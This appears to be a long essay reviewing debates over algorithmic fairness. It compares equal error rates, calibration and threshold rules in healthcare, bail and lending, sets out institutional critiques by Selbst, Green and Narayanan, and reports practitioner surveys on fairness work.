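In group A, 720 patients are healthy, and the clinic tests 117 of them (half of the 90 and 30% of the 240), a false positive rate of 16.3%. In group B, 800 are healthy and the clinic tests 45, a rate of 5.6%. The clinic applies the same rule to both groups, but a larger share of group A's healthy patients have risks above the threshold. The same effect occurs in Hedden's example of coins and rooms.

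Error rates depend on the spread of risk, so they can improve even when risk scores become less informative. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel imagined a court that detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of rearrest for a violent crime. They made the scores of Black defendants steadily less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. This lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants, because the average was below the threshold. The rate matched that of white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance. At that point, a Black defendant who was later rearrested had a 57% chance of having a higher risk score than one who was not, down from 76% originally.

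More arrests can also lower the rate at which a court wrongly detains people. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. If prosecutors start charging another 100 Black people with minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all as low-risk, the rate falls to 100 in 500, or 20%. The measure improves even though the new policy has arguably made Black people worse off.

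### How parity can harm both groups

The clinic could satisfy equalized odds by using a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B.

| | Group A, one threshold | Group A, equalized odds | Group B, one threshold | Group B, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 16.3% | 10% | 5.6% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 23.9% | 40% | 47.5% | 40% |
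| Total cost | 217.5 | 240 | 187.5 | 200 |

This is the least harmful way to equalise the error rates, but it leaves both groups worse off. In group A, 90 patients with a 50% risk no longer get a worthwhile test. In group B, 50 patients with a 30% risk get a test that does them more harm than good on average.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in survey data on about 15,000 American adults. At the recommended risk threshold of 1.5% for diabetes screening, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss screening, while some white Americans at low risk would have unnecessary tests.

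In the Broward County example, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to detain white defendants with a risk above 17% and Black defendants with a risk above 31%. (Corbett-Davies and Goel swap the groups in one sentence, but their discussion makes clear which threshold applies to which.) This holds white defendants to too strict a standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that Black communities would suffer more crime, because most violent crime takes place within communities. The increase in crime is less certain, since the same change frees Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%, most of whom would not commit a violent crime.

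Corbett-Davies and colleagues make their strongest case with the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released on the care management programme. With about 1,000 places, a rule that enrolled the patients most likely to have high costs would include 205 Black patients, and 758 of all the patients enrolled would have high costs. Equalising false negative rates would cut these numbers to 113 and 747. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the original rule missed a smaller share of those who did, and equalising the rates required a higher threshold for enrolling Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern reversed, and equal rates would have given Black patients more places. The researchers reply that even then nobody has explained why equal error rates would be the right stopping point.

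They also prove that, for almost every pair of risk distributions, the rule that minimises costs violates demographic parity and has unequal false positive rates. However, the theorem covers only exact equality, and does not show how far costs would rise above the minimum if small differences between groups were allowed.

College admissions are harder, because people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants for 250,000 places and tested five causal definitions, including counterfactual fairness. For any rule that satisfied one of them, another rule could have produced a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. Only a lottery satisfied counterfactual fairness. In the simulation, a student might have had any test score if they had been of another race, so students had to have the same chance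 of admission whatever their score. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates are less restrictive and sometimes allow one of the best available trade-offs.

They also criticise calibration. A bank could assess applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their income and credit history, and refuse nearly everyone in poorer Black neighbourhoods. Its scores would be calibrated if Black and white applicants from the same postcode defaulted equally often, but it would still turn away many Black applicants who would have repaid.

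Leaving out race can also do harm. A diabetes model without race underestimates Asian patients' risk, so a nominal threshold of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that using race has drawbacks, such as encouraging false beliefs about innate differences, and that these may sometimes outweigh the gain in accuracy.

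### Whose interests the definitions serve

Employers and job applicants often want different things, unlike clinics and their patients, who mostly want the same thing. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most fairness definitions favour the decision-maker. In his example, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees predicted to add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias, because the algorithm is maximising profits as intended.

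Equalized odds and predictive parity permit unequal hiring as long as differences in productivity explain it. Kasy proves that both criteria come close to holding as an employer's decisions approach those it would make if it knew each candidate's true productivity. If past injustice has made one group less productive on average, the employer can satisfy both criteria and still hire fewer people from that group.

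The proof supports a narrower conclusion than Kasy's claim that these definitions encode profits. No real employer predicts almost perfectly, and with ordinary predictions the most profitable rule can violate the criteria by a wide margin, just as the clinic's cheapest rule does. Meeting the criteria can therefore cost a decision-maker money, as it did for the lender that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar simulated. But the criteria allow inequality that follows from real differences in productivity, whatever caused those differences.

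Demographic parity is an exception because it ignores productivity. Kasy considers it closer to what matters but still insufficient, because the same job may improve one person's life more than another's, and equal hiring rates between groups can hide large inequalities within them.

He proposes measuring how a decision rule changes the distribution of welfare, which could mean income, health or something broader. For each person, Y¹ is their welfare if selected and Y⁰ their welfare if not. An analyst works out each person's welfare Y under a given rule and averages v(Y), where the function v gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. If v is the logarithm of income, a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 counts about three times as much as a rise from $40,000 to $50,000. The analyst can then compare rules by their averages, perhaps also giving some weight to the decision-maker's profits.

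### Lending rules over time

Some consequences of a lending decision appear only later. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the score on average only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 67%. A lender that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. On average, borrowers between 67% and 80% would benefit from loans the lender does not want to make, while a loan would harm those below 67%. A parity rule that requires more lending to a disadvantaged group could therefore help or harm it, depending on how far the lender has to lower its cutoff.

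*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) concludes that nobody can foresee the effect of imposing a fairness criterion without carefully modelling its delayed outcomes. It suggests that a bank could raise a disadvantaged group's average credit score as much as possible by lending to more of that group than would maximise profit, but stopping before it reaches people unlikely to benefit. Its model assumes that being refused a loan leaves a person's score unchanged on average.

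Demographic parity does better in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which simulated lending with 301,526 credit scores. Equal opportunity improved both groups' positions. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group for a time but eventually left everyone better off.

A fairer rule may even pay for itself. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, modelled a lender that chooses a rule using past data, by weighing its own losses against fairness, and then meets the same applicants again with changed scores. They considered two measures of fairness:

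- A Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at how the worse-off group fares. Giving it more weight never lowers any group's approval rate. Enough weight on fairness reduces the lender's later losses if disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point become less costly to it when approved than when refused.
- An egalitarian measure looks at the gap between groups and may lower the advantaged group's approval rate. The lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must then also exceed its loss on the advantaged one.

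In a test of the model that used American credit scores and counted only the results of loans actually made, rules that gave fairness a small weight did worse than some fairer rule. They left either the lender or the applicants worse off, and neither better off. But if the lender measures its losses by the accuracy of its decisions, it can appear to gain when applicants become less able to repay, because clearly unqualified people are easy to refuse correctly.

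The studies reach different conclusions about parity mainly because their models are based on different assumptions about how loans and refusals change people's scores. None of the studies followed real borrowers to measure those changes.

### Reaching more people or predicting better

A public agency that judges its work by consequences may do more good by spending money on something other than its algorithm. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares screening more people with improving predictions as ways of finding people in need. In its model, an agency ranks everyone by predicted welfare, such as income, and screens as many people as it can, starting with the lowest. Success is the share of the worst-off whom it screens. The model assumes that screening anyone else does no harm and that welfare and prediction errors both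 follow bell curves. The quality of the predictions then depends only on R², the share of the variation in welfare that they explain.

Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off 20%, can screen 20% of the population and has an R² of 0.25. The formula gives these results:

| | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|
| Current system | 44% |
| R² raised to 0.45 | 54% |
| Screening expanded to 40% of people | 69% |

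Expanding access adds about 2.4 times as much as improving the predictions, so the agency should choose it unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small improvement in access adds at least as much as an equal improvement in prediction when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than are in the group it wants to find. Most current systems fall within this range, explaining about 20% of the variation. Better prediction adds more when the existing system explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and the agency has exactly enough places. Predictions of long-term unemployment from the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern, and the advantage of access was greater for larger changes.

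The result applies to offers of job advice or money, where helping someone who does not need it does little harm. It does not apply to bail, because detaining more people harms those who would not have reoffended.

### Who sets the costs and who bears them

Someone has to decide that a missed case is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. Card and Smith are sympathetic to judging decisions by their consequences, but they conclude in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone and that the choice is political. People can disagree about whose welfare counts, how to compare one person's welfare with another's, and how much weight the distant future deserves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that these choices are difficult and point to surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing goals in public programmes.

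Surveys may not settle whether decisions should be judged by their consequences, because people do not always judge fairness that way. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a system for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B.

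When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, people preferred equal accuracy. When the models differed in accuracy, people tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer. This counts against parity as a universal rule, but it hardly supports the consequentialists, because a system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for race B and no worse for race A than one that keeps the gap. Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through university mailing lists, student residences and data science groups, so the participants were probably not typical of patients.

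Card and Smith's second objection is that total welfare doesn't show who loses, since two policies with the same total may distribute it very differently. In the clinic example, equalized odds raised the total cost in both groups but did not harm every patient. Of the 50 patients in group B who were tested only because of equalized odds, 15 had the disease, and the single threshold would have missed them. Kasy's weighting partly addresses this objection by giving priority to people who are worse off, but someone still has to choose the weights.

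The most practical difficulty is that the effects of a decision may be unknown. Kasy's method compares people with the same recorded features who received different decisions. An algorithm with a strict threshold makes this comparison impossible because it gives everyone with the same features the same decision. Making some decisions by lottery would allow the comparison, but a court could hardly detain defendants at random.

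Predicting who is in need does not solve this problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much each patient would gain from the care management programme and found almost no correlation (0.05) between that gain and the patient's number of chronic conditions. The sickest patients were therefore not usually the ones the programme would help most. The estimate comes from a simple statistical model, and only an experiment could properly confirm it. If it is right, a hospital that selected patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost would choose sicker patients without necessarily improving health by much.

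Biased arrest records also make a single threshold effectively stricter for the group that police arrest more readily. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less biased than drug arrests, but admit that there is usually no perfect solution.

### When costs differ between groups

The two views differ less once the harm from errors can vary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and that a court might therefore use a higher threshold for single parents. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a similar argument that detaining Black defendants may do more social harm than detaining white defendants.

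The threshold formula can also be used in reverse to find how harmful each error would have to be to justify a particular rule. If a missed case does 1.5 units of harm in both groups, the clinic's thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2 are right for someone who thinks a wrong flag does 2.25 units of harm in group A and 0.375 in group B. It is hard to see why an unnecessary medical test would do six times as much harm in one group as in the other. A large difference is easier to defend for detention, if imprisonment has already taken many parents and earners from one community.

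Valdrighi and colleagues express parity in terms of harm to the people affected. If every loan refusal does the same harm, equalising the average harm between groups gives demographic parity. If a refusal harms only people who would have repaid, equalising the average gives a version of equal opportunity. The choice between these two definitions therefore depends partly on whether refusing a loan harms someone who would have defaulted.

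Supporters of both views can therefore accept different thresholds for different groups, and both need to know how much harm each error does. They can also agree, as Long and Hellman do, that a gap in error rates is worth investigating. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, likewise treats fairness measures as diagnostics rather than constraints. The two sides still disagree about what to do if an investigation finds that the risk estimates are accurate and each type of error does equal harm in both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel would leave the gap alone, while someone who considers equalized odds a requirement would close it even if that left both groups somewhat worse off.

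## The case that fairness belongs to institutions, and the defence of formal measures

Consequentialists and supporters of parity both judge an algorithm by the decisions that would follow if officials acted on its scores, but officials often do something else. A table of scores and outcomes also leaves out a court's rules about whom it may detain, who can challenge a score and what support a released defendant gets. Some critics therefore argue that an algorithm's statistics are weak evidence of whether the institution using it treats people fairly.

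### What abstraction leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that calling software fair apart from its social setting is a "category error". They object to the use of abstraction, the habit programmers learn of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Abstraction lets programmers use the same method for loans, hiring and bail, but the paper argues that it doesn't work for fairness.

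Their main example is a risk score that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score's designer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if a court uses certain thresholds. But the guarantee holds only if judges follow the score, and they may instead ignore it or depart from it in biased ways.

Suppose each of two groups contains 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags 200 in each. Judges detain only flagged defendants, but they release a quarter of those flagged in the first group and half of those flagged in the second. The tool's false positive rate is 20% for both groups, but the court detains 15% of the defendants who would not reoffend in the first group and 10% in the second.

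How judges responded to risk scores also mattered in Kentucky. Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that introducing the scores there helped white defendants more than Black ones, although the scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, a difference nobody could have discovered from the scores alone. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

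Selbst and colleagues call the failure to model the whole system the framing trap, and they describe four others:

- The portability trap: a tool designed for one setting may be unfair in another, even if both settings are courts.
- The formalism trap: a formula can't capture everything that fairness means. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical.
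- The ripple effect trap: a tool changes the people who use it. Judges who see predictions of dangerousness when passing sentence may give less weight to rehabilitation.
- The solutionism trap: designers who start from the technology never ask whether anyone should build it.

An auditor can avoid much of the framing trap by measuring the judges' decisions as well as the scores. The rates of 15% and 10% in the example are ordinary false positive rates, calculated from the decisions instead of the scores. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers can analyse fairness again once they include human decisions in the system. The formalism trap is harder to avoid, because an auditor can't tell from counts of outcomes why an employer fired someone.

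### Green's way around the impossibility

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates looks inescapable only because researchers study decisions in isolation. He borrows a distinction from legal and political theory between formal equality, which means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, and substantive equality, which means removing the social hierarchies that disadvantage some groups before and after that moment.

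Green's central example is a perfect risk score, which would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. He holds that discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime, and that the resulting difference in risk is real, not just a product of biased arrests. A perfect score would then flag a larger share of Black defendants, and a court that followed it would detain them at a higher rate. In Green's view, this would punish Black communities for injustices already done to them, and better predictions couldn't prevent it because the score is already perfect.

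Green proposes three steps for reform, which he applies to pretrial release:

1. Diagnose the inequality. A reformer asks whether the gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. Green answers yes to both. Detention costs defendants their freedom, makes conviction more likely and reduces their later employment.
2. Look for reforms on either side of the decision. Before it, better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime and so narrow the gap in risk. After it, courts can detain fewer people, respond to high risk with support, or limit the damage that detention does.
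3. Ask whether algorithms can help. Several American states use them to speed up the clearing of criminal records. Other algorithms could direct support to high-risk defendants.

If the answer to both questions in the first step is no, Green would use the ordinary formal criteria.

The "escape" in his title is partly an overstatement. Reforms before the decision work by bringing base rates closer together, and the theorems always made an exception for equal base rates. Reforms after the decision leave the conflict in place but make it less harmful. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, suppose a court detains everyone flagged, then stops detaining people charged with misdemeanours or non-violent felonies, who make up 80% of every category in the table:

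| | Detaining everyone flagged | Detaining only for violent felonies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly detained in group A | 150 (30%) | 30 (6%) |
| Wrongly detained in group B | 90 (12.9%) | 18 (2.6%) |
| Detained people who would have reoffended, both groups | 560 | 112 |

The false positive rate is still 2.3 times as high in group A, but the court wrongly detains 192 fewer people, compared with only 86 fewer under the repair that satisfied equalized odds.

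The last row shows the possible downside, since the court also releases 448 people who go on to reoffend. Green's case therefore depends on evidence about crime. He reports that reoffending did not rise in several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for such charges. He also cites research in which detention prevented crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to commit it later, with no net effect. This evidence supports the reform better than any argument about the theorems does.

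Offering help in place of punishment doesn't remove the conflict either. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected people for help, and it harmed the patients it missed. A county with 300 high-risk defendants and 100 places in a housing scheme would still have to choose who got a place, and different fairness criteria could favour different people.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) traces the trouble with many fairness methods to what philosophers call ideal theory. In its simplest form, this means imagining a perfectly just world, finding a difference between that world and ours, and supporting whatever policy removes that difference. Two groups might have equal loan approval rates in a just world, but it doesn't follow that a lender should impose equal rates now. That depends on how the difference arose, who is responsible for it and what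 the policy would do. The same questions apply to Green's reforms, which is another reason the evidence on released defendants matters.

### COMPAS without the racial gap

Narayanan, who worked in the field, reached a similar view. He spent about five years co-writing a textbook on fairness, an experience he calls an exercise in disillusionment, and then moved to other subjects. In his essay on the category error, he imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS and asks whether using the tool would then be just.

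People could still object to using risk scores to detain defendants. Detaining people for crimes they might commit arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Imprisonment also affects families and neighbourhoods, and a better tool may delay deeper reform. Narayanan doesn't say which of these objections succeed, but he complains that arguments about disparities have overshadowed them.

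An extreme case supports him by showing that comparisons between groups can't reveal a wrong that an institution does equally to everyone. A court that detained every defendant would have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0% in every group. It would satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity, but hardly anyone would call it fair.

Hiring software has a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test validity, meaning whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A tool that scored people at random would, on average, select the same share of every group, so a useless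 tool could pass an audit of selection rates.

Narayanan thinks such tools do harm even if they treat all races and both sexes alike, because they make people perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use them mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres. An audit of one tool can't reveal this pattern, because everyone the tool assesses is applying for that kind of work. He suspects that employers buy the software partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose good workers, in which case making it less biased would leave that problem unsolved.

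A second group of harms comes from missing rights of appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over such a system brought down the government in 2021. An audit before launch does little for someone who is later wrongly accused. But appeals need staff, and organisations often automate to save on staff. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that vendors repeatedly promised full automation and then, when errors appeared, pointed to fine print that required a human to make the final decision.

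The remaining disputes are political. A 2016 investigation found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered more than twice as large a share of white residents as of Black residents. The company said it had chosen the delivery areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates the effects of past racism, but he doesn't think scholars can determine how much of the gap Amazon should close. Someone could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He wants the public to settle such questions, and warns that it will fiercely resist any rule it finds unacceptable.

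Much of this last argument concerns strategy. A rule can be right but unpopular, and a minority would have little protection if fairness required the majority's approval every time. Democratic politics has already produced laws against discrimination, which courts apply without a public debate about each employer. Narayanan's point is stronger where there is no such law, and there may be none on how much a retailer should spend to offset segregation it didn't create.

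### Designing the whole decision system

Narayanan instead proposes studying what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, which are public or private organisations where people and software make decisions together. He divides their work into setting goals, making policies and deciding individual cases.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials usually work out their values while choosing between particular policies. Software needs an explicit goal, and if officials don't supply one, programmers may pick whichever is easiest to code. Narayanan argues that algorithms for allocating donated organs have favoured total benefit, such as the number of lives saved, over other moral considerations, and that few members of the public noticed the change. He wants organisations to set goals through a process that reflects a compromise among the people affected and that outsiders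 can follow.

When researchers evaluate policies, he wants them to weigh harms they usually leave out. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given amount of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it.

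Numbers can support an argument against the whole practice of detention by risk score without comparing any groups. A threshold for detention can be set by weighing the harms of the two kinds of error. If wrongly detaining someone did nine times as much harm as failing to detain someone who would commit a crime, a court should detain only people with at least a 90% risk. Among the Broward County defendants whom COMPAS rated High, about three-quarters had a new arrest of any kind, so even a High rating would not justify detention.

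Narayanan would also count the cost of human work. A slightly more accurate model may not be worth using if it is harder to explain and so makes appeals and oversight more expensive. Organisations can also make changes outside the model, such as recruiting more applicants from groups that rarely apply.

Officials need some discretion in individual cases because no policy covers everything. Viana Ferguson, a former content moderator for Facebook, recalled a picture of a white family with a Black child, captioned with a line about a home needing a pet. She couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered a meaning that came from the picture and the caption together. Judges who override risk scores often do so for moral reasons that the scores don't take into account, such as a young defendant's lesser culpability.

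But discretion also has dangers. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and these judges apparently used information it lacked. He wants researchers to find out what they do and redesign the tools to help the other judges.

He envisages software that could eventually explain a decision to the person affected, handle simple appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a human. In August 2025 he thought this was a long way off, and language models have improved considerably since then. Until such systems exist, he wants predictive tools to support human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

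### What formal measures are good for

Narayanan still sees a use for fairness measures. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt treated equal error rates as a meaningful measure, but held that all such measures are at best diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination somewhere in the system, and that designers should never treat them as constraints.

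In the earlier example of 80 applicants without credit records, a lender that treated equal approval rates for creditworthy people as a constraint would approve most of the 80. A lender that treated the gap in approval rates as a diagnostic would investigate why it existed, and might start collecting rent records. A constraint can also hide the original fault, because adjusting the thresholds removes the gap that would have prompted an investigation. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the same textbook, adds that only a small fraction of the possible remedies for unfairness are technical.

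A fixed limit on gaps between groups may sometimes be justified, because a regulator responsible for thousands of employers can't investigate them all, and a limit is easier to enforce than a duty to look into gaps. But people can aim for the limit and forget its purpose. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of discrimination. Some practitioners now enforce the 80% figure strictly while overlooking other kinds of bias.

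Abebe and colleagues offer the fullest defence of formal work against the charge that it ignores deeper injustice. They accept that technology can't solve social problems by itself, but describe four things computing research can still do.

Computing's most familiar role in social change is to diagnose problems. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several commercial systems for analysing faces worked less well for women and for people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict facial recognition. But diagnosing a problem doesn't ensure that it will be solved. Abebe and colleagues point out that the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration is well known, yet there isn't enough will to end them.

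Formal work also requires people to state their goals. The designer of a pretrial tool has to specify the outcome it predicts, and a defence lawyer or campaigner can then object to that choice. Some tools, for example, predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, although bail law is concerned with flight and violence, and many people miss court because they have no transport or have confused the date.

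Even a goal that everyone shares can be ambiguous. Suppose a city wants to protect families from financial ruin but can help only one of two households. Help would cut the first household's risk from 90% to 80% and the second's from 40% to 5%. The city should help the second if it wants to minimise the expected number of ruined households, but the first if it wants to minimise the risk of the household in most danger. Abebe and colleagues found that switching between these aims can completely reverse the order in which households receive help.

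Green objects that this kind of clarity is narrow, because spelling out the trade-offs between releasing and detaining defendants can make those seem the only two options. The objection is fair, but it applies to the list of options, and an analyst can add supported release once someone proposes it.

A third use is rebuttal, or proving that a technical fix can't work. The impossibility theorems are an example, and Green's own argument starts from them. Computing experts also told US immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The authorities later abandoned their plan to use one.

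Rebuttal can backfire if people respond by improving the tool. Making facial recognition equally accurate for all races would not satisfy someone who objects to police surveillance, and might make the surveillance more effective.

Finally, an algorithm can draw attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* describes three automated systems in American public services, but her main concern is poverty. Abebe and colleagues think the book reached more readers because it was about technology. They also warn that readers drawn by the technology may blame the software for wrongs that existed long before it.

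Narayanan himself names cases in which concern about a disparity led to change. Facebook altered how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool that was biased by sex, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He considers such cases rare and says that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. This supports measurement as well as campaigning, because campaigners are more persuasive when they can say how large a disparity is. The health algorithm's manufacturer, for instance, began work on a correction after researchers measured the gap.

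### Whether fairness work displaces deeper reform

A more serious charge is that fairness work prolongs injustice. Green argues that adopting risk scores makes detention look like the proper response to high risk, and so hinders alternatives to jail. Abebe and colleagues describe a similar possibility in education, where equalising a university's offers between groups could replace the harder work of improving high schools in poor areas.

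The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often it occurs. Narayanan acknowledges that many scholars assert or imply it and that it is hard to test, because a researcher would need to know which reforms would otherwise have happened. His best evidence comes from hiring, where vendors gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding any scrutiny of validity. This shows that companies can exploit an audit, but not that anyone would have demanded proof of validity if nobody had asked about bias.

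Some evidence points the other way. Los Angeles used a system that ranked homeless people for scarce housing, which Eubanks criticised for treating a basic need as something to ration. According to Abebe and colleagues, the same system helped the city produce a strategy report on homelessness in 2016, and funding for low-income housing and homelessness services later increased. Green cites ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS as the kind of work that could help justify structural reform by exposing the false promises of risk scores. Measuring an algorithm's errors can therefore help people who want to abolish it as well as those who want to repair it.

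### What a designer can do

Green concedes that his approach gives no "precise roadmap". If a county asks a designer to build a pretrial risk tool, his questions may help her decide whether to take the job. But she can't build houses or repeal criminal laws, and if she works for a vendor, she may have no say in how the court treats people it considers high-risk.

Selbst and colleagues give her more to work with. They recommend considering the five traps in reverse order, so she would begin by asking whether a tool is appropriate at all. That means comparing it with the court's existing practice and with other policies, such as a presumption of release for anyone charged with a non-violent offence. If the tool is still the best option, or the law requires one, she can:

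- run a pilot to find out how judges respond to the scores
- ask the court to let defence lawyers challenge a score because of errors in the data or their client's circumstances
- check that the assumptions in any borrowed code hold in this particular court
- state which uses the tool is and isn't suitable for
- apply the fairness criteria to the decision to detain or release, as well as to the score.

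Most of this is advice a designer could follow, though much of it requires the court's cooperation. It also supports the conclusion that formal measures are useful but insufficient. They can establish who bears the mistakes, including mistakes that arise from the protections the critics recommend, but not whether a court should detain people for their predicted crimes or whether a hiring tool works.

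Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly accuses 100 of the 1,000 honest claimants in each of two groups. The agency introduces a right of appeal, and every appeal succeeds, but 60 of the people accused in the first group appeal and only 30 in the second.

| Honest claimants still accused | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| After appeals | 40 (4%) | 70 (7%) |

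Appeals help both groups but create a gap between their false positive rates. An agency that required equal rates could close the gap by abolishing appeals, which would leave 90 more people wrongly accused. If the agency instead treated the gap as a sign of a possible problem, it would find out why so few people in the second group had appealed, and might discover that the form was available in only one language.

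## What practitioners say they need

An agency needs someone with the data, time and permission to investigate a gap in error rates. Studies suggest that many people who build predictive models lack at least one of these. But researchers have mostly offered them definitions of fairness and methods for making a finished model satisfy one of those definitions.

### What product teams asked for in 2019

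Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) carried out the first systematic study of commercial teams, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten large companies, who worked on products such as search engines, chatbots and software that marks essays. They then surveyed 267 practitioners. In the main interviews, they asked people to recall a time when fairness had become a problem. They also asked them to imagine an oracle that could answer any question about it, so that people wouldn't limit their requests to what they thought possible.

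An engineer working on essay-marking software wanted to know which schools to collect essays from. To mark Black students fairly, the software needed examples of their high-scoring essays, but these were rare in the data, and the company had to pay people to mark every essay it collected. Researchers at the time mostly treated the training data as fixed and adjusted the model, but many of the interviewees thought the data was the most important thing to change. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data.

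Teams also wanted to know which groups to check, how many more examples they needed, whether a single complaint indicated a wider fault, and what else a fix might break. Between 62% and 71% of respondents rated each kind of help very or extremely useful. These percentages are weak evidence of priorities, because few people would reject a hypothetical tool that requires nothing from them.

Some of the best repairs didn't involve a fairness definition. One team's image-captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

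Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad publicity, and they acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually motivated. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles facing people who already care about fairness than of what a typical team does.

### What has changed since

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on projects in 23 countries. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the sample is less likely to consist of people who were already enthusiastic about it.

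| What participants reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Little or no evaluation of fairness | 12 |
| Ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in for fairness | 11 |
| Explicit fairness metrics | 3 |
| Data problems as a challenge in applying fairness | 12 |
| Unclear definitions or metrics as a challenge | 4 |
| Lack of time as a challenge | 1 |
| Leaving fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |

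The first three rows add up to 26, but they overlap, and at least two people appear in two of them.

Using overall performance to judge fairness is a serious mistake. One participant said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Suppose a model is right for 90% of the 900 people in one group but only 50% of the 100 people in another, which is no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is 86%, so it would count as fair by his standard.

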